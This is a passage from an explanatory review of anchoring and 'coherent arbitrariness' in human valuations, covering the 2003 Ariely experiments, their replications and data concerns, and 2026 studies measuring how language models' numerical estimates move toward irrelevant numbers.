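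The follow-up poetry experiment of 2005 is a stricter test, because students could see that a digit had decided whether they considered paying or being paid. Ariely and colleagues still found that 49 percent of those who had considered paying would attend for free, compared with 9 percent of those who had considered being paid. Neither group could easily have inferred anything about the poetry from the digit.

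Psychologists have several other explanations. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes one theory, effortful adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and try values further and further from it until they reach one that seems plausible enough. A low anchor therefore leaves them near the bottom of their plausible range, and a high one near the top. This explains what the precedent account does not, which is why a student who rejects $90 still names a high price. She works her way down from $90 and stops soon after entering her range.

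A different theory, scale distortion, holds that the anchor changes how people use the response scale, not how they perceive what they are judging. After someone has thought about 10 cents, 60 cents feels like a lot, so she can express the same dislike of a noise with a smaller sum. This would explain why the anchor moved prices but had no detectable effect on the annoyance ranks. But *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced numerical estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, and that the number people considered just before an estimate had little effect. Experiment 5 is also hard to reconcile with scale distortion, since a group that had just seen 90 cents should have found 45 cents rather small.

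Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, offers an older comparison. In a procedure associated with S. S. Stevens, people hear tones and give each one a number in proportion to its loudness. The experimenter sometimes fixes the scale by assigning a reference tone a value, such as 100, called the modulus. Without a modulus, one person may call a tone 8 and another may call it 200, but the ratios between their numbers for different tones are fairly similar. In the late 1990s, Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues pointed out that willingness to pay is also an open-ended scale, and they expected it to have the same mixture of arbitrary levels and stable ratios.

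Ariely and colleagues reply that loudness points mean nothing until someone defines them, but people should know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures and conveniences. They say that asking for prices in undefined points would have produced predictable and uninteresting results. They add that Experiment 6 found the same pattern with seconds of noise and ounces of a drink, which are also well defined.

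The reply explains why the result is surprising, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. People ought to have a modulus for dollars, but the experiments suggest they often don't use one. Experiment 6 is the better part of the reply because its choices had real consequences. If an anchor changes which of two experiences a person will undergo, it affects more than how she reports them.

Evaluability is one explanation for why valuations are orderly. Some attributes are hard to judge alone because people have no standard for them, but easy to judge side by side. In a study that Ariely and colleagues describe, people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately rated the first more highly, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 5,000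 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second.

On this view, students price the better wine higher because the comparison is easy, and they don't need to remember a precedent. This view is compatible with imprinting, which also assumes that students know which wine is better. It explains why a number can shift prices so much, but not why a higher number leads to a higher price.

Consistency can also reflect what people think ought to matter. Ariely and colleagues give the example of a discrimination study in which people assess résumés with typically black or white names. Groups that each saw only one name might respond differently, but someone who saw both résumés would probably notice that race varied and try to treat them alike. Asking one person both questions can therefore hide an influence on their answers, though it can also reveal a preference.

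Of these explanations, the information account has the most evidence against it in this setting. The idea that people adjust from the anchor and then keep later answers consistent with their first can explain most of the 2003 results. But the experiments were not designed to distinguish adjustment from scale distortion, and both may contribute.

### Random buyers and orderly demand

Economists expect people to buy less of something when its price rises. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that this would happen on average even if people bought at random, so it doesn't prove that buyers have settled preferences. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) illustrates his result with onions. If a shopper has a fixed grocery budget and onions become more expensive, the most onions she could buy goes down. Even if she fills her basket at random, she will on average take home fewer.

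Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. A shopper with a budget I spends a random share α of it on one good, at price p, and the rest on another. She buys αI/p units of the first good on any given trip, so over many trips

average quantity = (average α) × I / p,

which falls as p rises. Becker assumed that all shares were equally likely, which makes the average share one half. Peck's proof works for any distribution of shares, as long as the average is above 0 and below 1.

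For example, suppose she has $60 to spend on tea and coffee, which both cost $3 a packet. On average she buys ten packets of each. If the price of tea rises to $6, her average falls to five packets of tea. Part of the drop occurs because her budget buys less, so economists also ask what she would buy if she were compensated for the price rise. With $90 she could just afford the old average basket of ten packets of each, but she would buy an average of 7.5 packets of tea and 15 of coffee. A careful shopper who always preferred to spend half her budget on each would buy exactly these amounts. On a single trip, however, the random shopper might buy two packets of tea or twelve.

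Becker also considered buyers who repeat their old purchases when they can, as Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013). After a compensated rise in the price of tea, those who used to buy a lot of it can no longer afford to, so average purchases fall again. The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had shown how buyers respond to prices but not where the prices come from. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer answer with a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, in which computer programs made random bids and offers within a budget constraint. After a few rounds, the programs traded near the prices that standard theory predicts.

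Becker's result has since become a benchmark. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as an alternative hypothesis to rational choice. This is sensible, because we can't learn much about preferences from a test that random buyers would usually pass.

Random buying differs from coherent arbitrariness. In Becker's example, the order comes from the budget and appears only in averages. A random shopper would often contradict herself and would have no reason to price a better wine above a worse one, whereas the people in the 2003 experiments were orderly as individuals. In both cases, a downward-sloping demand curve, which shows people buying less at higher prices, doesn't establish that stable values produced it.

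### Did any real preference survive the anchor?

Ordinal utility requires only that people choose consistently. Ariely and colleagues accept that it can describe choices in narrow circumstances, when people are aware of what has changed. But they deny that such a description reveals underlying preferences "in any nonvacuous sense." They therefore conclude that giving consumers what they choose need not make them better off.

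A milder reading is that people's relative preferences were real, and only the translation into money was arbitrary. In the model, r would be real and s arbitrary. The wines are weak evidence for this. Ariely and colleagues say that the descriptions, which drew on a wine magazine, made it obvious which bottle was superior, so a student could rank them without any taste of her own. The noise durations are not much stronger evidence, because anyone can apply the rule that more of a bad thing should cost more.

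The annoyance ranks are more informative because people have no obvious rule for deciding whether five minutes of noise is worse than a carton of spoiled milk. The digits did not detectably change these ranks, which suggests that the students were drawing on something the anchor had not created. But this is a single null result, and the study compared groups without checking whether each student would give the same ranking a week later.

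Even on the milder reading, an arbitrary exchange rate with money matters a lot, because money spent on one good can't be spent on others. A student who offers $56 for a keyboard instead of $16 is giving up $40 worth of other things. If different goods have different anchors, comparisons between goods are distorted too. For example, if the person in the model prices the mug after a high anchor and the lamp after a low one, she will offer $15 for the mug and $10 for the lamp, although the lamp is worth twice as much to her.

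The poetry experiments are the hardest to reconcile with the milder reading. In one, Ariely and colleagues asked 91 MIT students whether they would pay $10 to hear ten minutes of their professor's poetry, and 73 others whether they would listen if they were paid $10. The students then put a price on one, three and six minutes. On average, the first group offered to pay and the second asked for payment, and both named larger sums for longer readings. When the researchers swapped the groups and asked about taking part in a study of decision-making, the answers again depended on whether the question was about paying or being paid. In the model, the first question had set the sign of s as well as its size. Changing the sign reverses the order of preference, because six minutes is the best option for someone who would pay to listen and the worst for someone who wants compensation.

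The wording probably contributed to this result, because the second group had to state the minimum payment they would accept. The follow-up experiment let everyone choose from a scale that ran from being paid $10 to paying $10. On average, both groups wanted to be paid, $4.46 in one and $1.13 in the other. So the first question did not reverse the average valuation, but it did change whether many students would attend for free.

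Ariely and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems about right for money prices but too strong for comparisons in general. People can have a real preference between two nuisances without a settled view of what either is worth in dollars. They may not even have a settled view of whether they want an ambiguous experience, such as a poetry reading.

One option is to keep only the stable comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging welfare by the coherent part of people's choices. Roughly, they count x as better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. Applied to the five options above, the rule keeps the seven comparisons that hold after both anchors. The chair still beats the lamp and the lamp still beats the mug, but the rule does not rank the chair against $25. With a wider range of anchors, fewer comparisons would hold.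 If s could be anything from $1 to $30, the three goods would keep their order, but none of the six comparisons between a good and a sum of cash would hold.

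## How well have the human results held up?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one team. Coherent arbitrariness involves two claims, and either could be wrong on its own. The first is that an irrelevant number shifts the prices people put on goods. The second is that the order of the goods and the ratios between their prices stay the same despite the shift. Other researchers have mostly tested the first claim, and they disagree about how large the shift is.

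Anchoring is well established for questions of fact. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a large project that repeated classic anchoring experiments in 36 samples and found stronger effects than the original study. Prices could be different because a buyer isn't guessing at an unknown fact. If she already knows what a keyboard is worth to her, a random number gives her no reason to change her mind.

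### Six goods, priced again

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the first 2003 experiment with students at UCLA. This time, a computer gave each student a random number between 0 and 99 as the anchor. The six goods were a class organizer, a cordless keyboard, a cordless mouse, a financial calculator, a design book and a box of chocolates. In each session, three randomly chosen students had one of their answers carried out with real money.

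Among these 78 students, the anchor had no detectable effect. For five of the six goods, students with anchors in the top fifth offered slightly less than those with anchors in the bottom fifth. A sample of this size can't rule out a weak effect, but a correlation of zero among 78 people would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.22, which is entirely below the range of correlations found in 2003 (0.32 to 0.52).

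Fudenberg and colleagues also asked two groups of 79 students for the lowest price at which they would sell such goods. The anchor was significantly correlated with the price of only one good in each group, the calculator in one and the mouse in the other. But in both groups, the students with the highest anchors asked for more on average than those with the lowest for all six goods. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude from this kind of pattern that anchoring is real but small. The consistency across goods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same students priced all six, and a few who ask a lot for everything would raise all six averages.

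Other teams found larger effects. In 2010 Oscar Bergman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 116 undergraduates in Sweden, using goods that included wine, chocolates and a design book. According to Yoon and colleagues, the anchoring effect was significant for five of the six goods. Participants whose anchors were in the highest fifth offered 2.7 times as much for the book as those in the lowest fifth, and 2.1 times as much for the Belgian chocolates.

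Yoon and colleagues then tried to find out why the results differed. The 2003 experiment used social security digits in a class, while the one at UCLA used a computer's random numbers in a laboratory, so they varied both features among 116 American undergraduates. The students took part either in class or through a recruitment system, and used either their social security digits or a draw from a deck of 100 numbered cards. The goods resembled those of 2003, except that vouchers for a normal and a fancy dinner replaced the two wines. All the students knew that their answers might lead to a real purchase.

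For each extra dollar in the anchor, the average price a student offered was 19 cents higher. Neither the source of the anchor nor the method of recruitment made a significant difference. In a second study, with 82 students, the researchers presented the task to one class as a lesson in measuring demand and to another as an experiment. The effect was 23 cents per dollar, and the presentation made no significant difference.

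Finally, they pooled the data from all the studies of buying prices and put the effects on a common scale. An effect of 0.23 on this scale means that a student whose anchor is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher than another student's will, on average, name a price 0.23 standard deviations higher.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the anchor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
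| Ariely and colleagues | 55 MBA students, US | Social security digits | 0.35 |
| Bergman and colleagues | 116 undergraduates, Sweden | Social security digits | 0.27 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first two studies | 198 undergraduates, US | Social security digits or cards | 0.23 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying prices | 78 undergraduates, US | Computer | −0.01 |

The first three effects do not differ significantly from one another, but the UCLA result is significantly smaller than each of them. The procedures that Yoon and colleagues varied can't explain the gap. In a separate analysis of 30 items from five studies, they estimate an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, about two thirds of the average in the 2003 experiment.

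### The noise, priced again

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the unpleasant-noise experiment. They played the original recording to 116 students at the University of Bologna. The anchors (10 cents, 50 cents or none), durations and pricing procedure were the same as in the 2003 experiment, except that prices were in euros.

The average price was 19.6 cents after the low anchor, 22.8 cents with no anchor and 25.2 cents after the high anchor. The high-anchor group asked for 29 percent more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50 percent more in 2003. The difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

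Even this gap depends on how one treats very high answers. Maniadis and colleagues followed the 2003 paper in counting every price above 100 cents as 101. Without that step, the two averages are almost identical, at 27.9 cents after the low anchor and 27.8 after the high one. The step is reasonable, though, because the random price never exceeded a euro, so students who asked for two euros or ten had all refused to listen at any price on offer.

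In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the research methods blog Data Colada, objected to calling this a failure to replicate. They mainly argue that the Bologna results are too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. The gap between the two groups was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.19 to 0.71. For the original study, Maniadis and colleagues calculate a gap of 0.94, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.38, so the two intervals overlap.

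Uri and colleagues add that nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and people round them. If a high anchor doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6, she might say 5 cents in both cases. Uri and colleagues suggest comparing the anchor's effect with the effect of duration, which should suffer from the same problems. Increasing the duration from 10 to 60 seconds raised prices by 84 percent in Bologna and 134 percent in the original experiment. In both experiments, the anchor's effect was about a third of the effect of duration.

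This seems a fair defence of the original direction, but the Bologna results also fit an effect of zero, so they still don't count as a success. Maniadis and colleagues call the experiment one small piece of evidence. They conclude from the wider literature that anchors do affect valuations, but that the size of the effect remains an open question. Fudenberg and colleagues mention another null result, in which Fabio Tufano found that anchors had no effect on the payment people wanted for drinking a bad-tasting liquid.

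### How much should a surprising first result count?

Maniadis and colleagues use the dispute to make a general argument about surprising findings. A result that is significant at the usual 5 percent level does not have a 95 percent chance of being true. That chance also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. They give the formula

probability that a significant result is true = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)].

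Here π is the share of hypotheses tested in a field that are true. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The significance level, α, is the chance that a study of a nonexistent effect gives a significant result, and is usually 0.05.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies have a power of 0.8. They will detect 80 of the true effects. They will also get significant results for 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. Of the 125 significant results, 80 are true, so the probability that a significant result is true is 64 percent.

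The probability that a positive finding is true falls to 33 percent if five teams independently test each hypothesis and we hear only that at least one of them found something, because each false hypothesis has had five chances to look true. Researchers may also lower the probability by steering their results, for example by trying several analyses and reporting the best one. If this turns a quarter of the results that should have been negative positive, the probability with a single team is 25 percent.

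Successful replications greatly raise the probability that an effect is real. With ten teams and the same starting assumptions, that probability is 22 percent if at least one team gets a significant result, 56 percent if at least two do, and 91 percent if at least three do.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 2003 paper's results on coherent arbitrariness. Maniadis and colleagues compare five of its experiments, and according to Uri and colleagues, four of the five had p-values below 0.01 and the other was below 0.02. If there were no effect, five independent studies would all reach even the 5 percent level only about once in three million attempts.

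Selective reporting is a more serious worry, and Uri and colleagues tested for it with a method called the p-curve. When researchers publish only the analyses that gave significant results, many of their p-values should lie just under 0.05. The p-values in the 2003 paper are mostly much smaller, so the test rejects selective reporting as the explanation. But neither the formula nor the p-curve can show that the underlying data are sound. Invented or altered data can also produce very small p-values.

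### Leaving the 2003 data out

That possibility needs considering because researchers have questioned the data in other papers by Dan Ariely. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the journal *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Two days earlier, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) had argued that someone had tampered with or fabricated the data. In one group of 20 people, for example, 18 had exactly the same scores on all three tasks as another participant. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

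According to Retraction Watch, another journal had already retracted a 2012 paper he co-wrote, over concerns about fabricated data, and two more of his papers carry expressions of concern. The 2003 pricing paper is not among these papers, and problems in one dataset don't show that another is false. Still, Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the original noise experiment no longer exist, so nobody can check those results and it would be unwise to rely heavily on them.

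They also question a test in that experiment, because its reported sample size seems too large for a comparison between the two anchor groups. This may not be a mistake. The experiment divided 132 people into six groups, by anchor and by the order of the durations. A test that estimated random variation from all six groups would have 132 − 6 = 126 degrees of freedom, which is the number in the paper.

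Weighted by number of participants, the effects in the table above average about 0.21 with the original 2003 experiment and 0.19 without it. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the case for anchored prices no longer depends on the original data. Two independent teams found clear effects in real purchases that looked hypothetical, and a third found no effect.

An irrelevant number can shift what people offer for ordinary goods. The typical shift is probably smaller than in 2003, when the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as the fifth with the lowest. In the first study by Yoon and colleagues, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.9. That is still a large effect for a meaningless number, but it leaves more room for people's own preferences.

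### When is the effect weaker?

Anchors might still work partly as hints, because some people believe that an anchor based on their social security number is informative. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, 34 percent of participants in one experiment and 15 percent in another believed this. If such beliefs drive the effect, a number drawn from a shuffled deck should have less influence.

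The source of the anchor doesn't seem to matter. In the first study by Yoon and colleagues, an extra dollar in the anchor added 21 cents to the average price when the number came from a card and 18 cents when it came from a social security number. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, so the source could matter somewhat. But the researchers used only cards in their next two studies and found clear anchoring effects in both.

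Real money doesn't remove the effect either, since all the studies in the table used it, but it may weaken the effect. Yoon and colleagues cite several experiments in which anchors had less influence when people had something at stake. They also say that field experiments, in which people make real purchases outside the laboratory, show weak effects or none. Fudenberg and colleagues report that one of these, by Jonathan Alevy, Craig Landry and John List, found no anchoring in what people would pay for peanuts and collectible sports cards. It is hard to say whether the stakes were responsible, because buyers in a market may also know the goods better than students in a laboratory.

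Familiarity with a good should weaken anchoring if people can recall a price and stick to it. In their third study, Yoon and colleagues asked about half of the students what they had paid for the same or similar goods before showing them any anchors. An extra dollar in the anchor added about 23 cents to the prices these students gave and 29 cents to the prices the others gave. The difference was not significant, so recalling past prices reduces anchoring little, if at all.

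Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring when 108 UCLA students set selling prices for simple lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of winning $100. The highest correlation for any of the six lotteries was 0.08. Chapman and Johnson had found a correlation of 0.45, but their lottery was hypothetical and awkward, with a 17 percent chance of $287 and an 83 percent chance of $18.50. Simple lotteries are easy to price by multiplying the prize by its probability. The UCLA students asked for an average of $47 for the 50 percent chance of $100, close to its average payout of $50.

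The instructions may also have weakened the anchor. To explain how to find a minimum price, the experimenters told everyone to imagine being offered $100 for the lottery, then $95, and so on until they had no preference between the money and the lottery. If people adjust from a starting number, these instructions gave everyone the same one, $100. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might have led to different results, but they doubt that the instructions could have hidden the effect of the random numbers.

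The range of the anchors matters more clearly. If nobody would pay more than $20 for a box of chocolates, anchors of $25 and $75 are both implausibly high, and there is no reason to expect them to lead to different prices. Yoon and colleagues measured this by calculating the share of stated prices that fell between $25 and $75. In their first study, the share was 8 percent for the chocolates and 67 percent for the keyboard. The correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. Across all the studies, a larger share went with a stronger anchoring effect.

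This explains part of the null result at UCLA, where students offered an average of only $4 for the class organizer and $5 for the chocolates. But it can't explain the keyboard result. Students offered an average of $31.50 for the keyboard, well within the range of the anchors, yet those with the highest numbers offered slightly less than those with the lowest.

It is unclear whether anchors affect buyers or sellers more. In 2004, Itamar Simonson and Aimee Drolet found a moderate effect on buying prices and none on selling prices. In 2013, Robert Sugden and colleagues found a stronger effect on selling prices than on buying prices.

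### Do the order and ratios survive?

Researchers designed the replications to measure the shift in prices, and most reported little about whether the shifted prices stay in proportion. Yoon and colleagues did not test this formally, but their published averages allow a check. In their first study, the average price of the fancy dinner rose from $28 in the lowest fifth of anchors to $51 in the highest. If the anchor multiplies all of a person's prices by roughly the same factor, the price of the normal dinner should have risen in proportion.

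| Fifth of students, by anchor | Fancy ÷ normal dinner, study 1 | Fancy ÷ normal dinner, study 2 | Keyboard ÷ mouse, study 1 | Keyboard ÷ mouse, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Second | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| Third | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| Fourth | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Highest | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.62 | 2.24 |

The fancy dinner and the keyboard have the higher average price in every group. The price ratios for the dinners show no trend in either study. The keyboard and mouse ratios are fairly steady in the first study but tend to rise with the anchor in the second. With only 15 to 25 students in each group, some variation is inevitable. These independent data support the 2003 finding that the prices of similar goods keep their order and stay roughly in proportion.

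Valuations are less consistent across goods of different kinds. In the first study, the students with the lowest anchors offered more for the mouse than for the art book ($20 versus $14). Those in the third and fourth fifths offered slightly more for the book, and those in the highest fifth again offered more for the mouse. The groups are too small to tell whether the anchor or chance caused these reversals.

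In the Bologna noise experiment, students asked for more money to hear longer noises, which is some further evidence that their valuations were orderly. The sequence of the durations also seems to have mattered, as it did in 2003. Students who began with the shortest noise asked for about 26 cents on average, and those who began with the longest asked for about 20. This gap is slightly larger than the one between the two anchor groups, and it fits the idea that people base later prices on their first one. But Maniadis and colleagues don't report testing the gap, and judging from the spread of their data, chance could also explain it (p is about 0.11).

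The lotteries at UCLA show that prices can be orderly without being arbitrary. In each fifth of the students, the average price was highest for a 50 percent chance of $100, lower for 25 percent and lowest for 10 percent. Since the random numbers had not shifted these prices, we can't tell from this result whether the order would have held if they had.

The third study by Yoon and colleagues is the most revealing about ratios, because students drew a new anchor for each good. The book's anchor could be as low as $5 or as high as $28, and the mouse's could be $5 or $30. On average, an extra dollar in a good's anchor added 26 cents to its price. If that average holds for these two goods, a high anchor instead of a low one would add about $6 to the price of either. A student with a high anchor for the book and a low one for the mouse would therefore value the book about $12 more, relative to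 the mouse, than if the anchors were swapped.

In the two earlier studies, the average prices of these goods differed by only $2 to $5, so the anchors could easily determine which of the two she prices higher. The steady ratios in the table come from students who considered the same number before pricing every good. A shopper who sees a different number with each product has no common anchor to keep her ratios steady.

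## Do language models' estimates move toward irrelevant numbers?

Questions of fact are the simplest place to look for anchoring in language models, because researchers can check the answers. The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1995:

anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

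In the wheel of fortune experiment, anchors of 65 and 10 led to median estimates of 45 and 25, so the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means both groups gave the same typical answer, and an index of 1 means their answers were as far apart as the anchors. The index is negative if answers move away from the anchors. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

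### Experiments the model may have read about

In 2023 Gaurav Suri and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, showed anchoring and several other human-like effects. That model is now several generations old, but the study illustrates a problem that also affects tests of newer models. Language models learn from text that describes the classic experiments and their results, so a test based on those experiments may be contaminated. Contamination could exaggerate anchoring if a model reproduces the human result from its training text, or hide it if the model recalls the right answer instead of estimating.

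Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. It contains two versions of each classic experiment, one with the textbook material and one with the same structure but invented content that is unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Each version comes with and without a statement that names the experiment. The invented content rules out simple recall of a famous question, though nobody can verify that it resembles nothing in the training data.

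In Solomon Asch's well-known conformity experiment, people judge the length of a line after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. Bose gave a text version of the task to gpt-oss-120B, a large downloadable model from OpenAI. It never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but it did so 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and also told it to be agreeable. That fell to 4 percent when invented symbols replaced the lines. A researcher who had run only the textbook version could have mistaken recall for a general tendency to conform.

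### Known facts and invented quantities

Anchoring followed a different pattern in the same benchmark. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median anchoring index was 0.000, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. On questions about invented quantities, such as figures for made-up commodities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01. Bose compares these results with a human figure of about 0.49, so the model moved less than people do on general-knowledge questions and about twice as much on invented quantities.

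Naming the experiment in the prompt slightly raised the index on invented quantities, from 0.95 to 1.01. When the prompt did not name the experiment, telling the model that it was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others lowered the index only to 0.90. Both changes are much too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of question. The model's ability to recall an answer seems to matter much more than whether the prompt reveals the purpose of the test.

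These are medians over 150 to 160 answers in each condition, so they may not reflect unusual responses. In 3 to 4 percent of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Some answers about known facts may also have moved, even though the median movement was zero. But Bose cites a test of eight models in which a researcher named Pagliaro also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities.

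In tests of anchoring, contamination may mainly hide the effect. The answer to the question about African countries in the United Nations has probably appeared many times in a modern model's training data, so a null result on that question would reveal little about how the model estimates numbers it hasn't learned.

### Bias, or sensible use of the only clue?

Even an index near 1 may not indicate bias. If a prompt mentions a number in connection with a commodity that doesn't exist, that number is the only information available, and Bose accepts that treating it as an estimate could be rational.

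A standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates makes the problem clearer. Suppose a person's own estimate is x, with a typical error of σx, and she then hears a number a from a source whose typical error is σa. If the errors are independent and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, her best answer is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × x + w × a, where w = σx² / (σx² + σa²).

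Suppose she thinks a river is 600 km long, give or take 100 km, and the source is typically off by 200 km. Then w is 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. If the source gives 1,000 km, she should answer 680, and if it gives 200 km, she should answer 520. Her anchoring index is (680 − 520) / (1,000 − 200), which is also 0.2. For someone who weighs evidence this way, the index equals the weight she gives to the new number.

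If she already knows the river's length, σx and w are both close to zero, but if she has no idea, σx is very large and w is close to 1. Bose found both results, so an ideal reasoner who treated the anchors as information could have produced them.

An ideal reasoner would give no weight to a number that came from chance, however little she knew about the river, because such a number carries no information about it. This is why Tversky and Kahneman's result, with numbers from a wheel of fortune, was so striking, and why it helps to give a model the same number twice with different accounts of where it came from.

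Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran this comparison on 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Each anchor appeared in two prompts, one attributing it to an unrelated random-number generator and the other to a reliable reference source. Every query used a fresh context.

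Jhang calculates the index from logarithms:

log anchoring index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The index measures proportional changes, so a question with an answer in the millions counts no more than one with an answer in the tens. If the true answer is 90, the anchors are 135 and 60. If a model's estimate is 99 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, its index is ln(1.1) / ln(2.25), or about 0.12.

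The difference between the reliable-source index and the random-number index measures how much the stated source affects a model's estimates. A model whose estimates move only toward the reliable number is using it as evidence, while equal movement toward both numbers means the source had no effect. A model whose estimates move toward neither may be able to recall the answer, which is not a failure because the "reliable" numbers in this experiment were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

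The models differed in how they responded to the source. With the random number, two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, had small average indices. The average for gpt-oss-120B was 0.04, meaning its answers were about 3 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one. This agrees well with the median of zero in the other benchmark. But the average was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba that ran without a reasoning step. Its answers were about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor, which was 2.25 times the low one.

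The Qwen result is hard to explain as sensible inference, because the questions had real answers and the prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random process. But the result is a descriptive figure from one model, and Qwen3-8B became much less sensitive, with an index of 0.34, when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number. The same change raised the index for gpt-oss-120B from 0.04 to 0.20, so asking for several estimates does not reliably reduce sensitivity.

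Borjigin and colleagues made a related distinction in AnchorBench, another 2026 benchmark, which according to Jhang separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Without such a distinction, a high score can mean either that irrelevant numbers sway a model's estimates or that the model is making good use of relevant information.

### Numbers from a slot machine

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) found that small models' estimates also moved toward irrelevant numbers. The researchers took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and preceded each with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's of the same length replaced the number.

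The model then chose from nine answers, which included the true value and both anchors. In one question, the true answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. Owusu and colleagues calculated the model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to each option, averaging over 20 random orders of the options.

The table shows the shift in the average answer as a share of the range of options. The options ranged from the low anchor to the high one, so the distance between the two shifts is roughly an anchoring index. The base model has only learned to predict text, while an "Instruct" model has been further trained to follow instructions.

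| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Approximate index | Questions where both shifts went toward the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 | 58% |

A number from a slot machine is no evidence about anything else, so these shifts look like errors. They are moderate in the Qwen models and small in the Llama models. Instruction tuning increased the average shift in Qwen, but both instruction-tuned models moved in the expected directions on fewer questions than their base versions.

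The multiple-choice format may contribute to the result. Because the anchor was one of the options, a tendency to repeat numbers from the prompt would also move the average toward it. This would still be an error, but its cause would be simpler than the effortful adjustment that may explain anchoring in people.

Confidence seems to matter as well as accuracy. Owusu and colleagues describe an earlier 2026 study, by Owusu and Feldman, in which models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Testing whether a model answers correctly without an anchor is therefore not enough to tell whether it will resist one. Two models might both give the right answer, one assigning it a probability of 95 percent and the other 30 percent, and an irrelevant number could easily change the second model's answer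 without changing the first's.

This fits the weighting formula in one respect, since a confident reasoner should give less weight to anything new, but responding to an irrelevant number is still not rational. Owusu and Feldman also found that susceptibility depends on post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, so a result for a base model may not hold for a chatbot built from it.

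### Following the number through the model

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts responsible for the effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that anchors shift the whole probability distribution over possible answers, a shift that a researcher could miss by looking only at the model's final reply.

Owusu and colleagues went further and looked for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that accounts for most of an effect. They first measured the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the anchor option. A number in the prompt narrows this gap. They then estimated how much each connection contributed to the change, and tested the highest-ranked connections as follows:

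1. They ran the model on the control prompt, which has no anchor.
2. They kept the activity along the selected connections and replaced the rest with activity from the run with the anchor.
3. They checked how much of the original gap remained.

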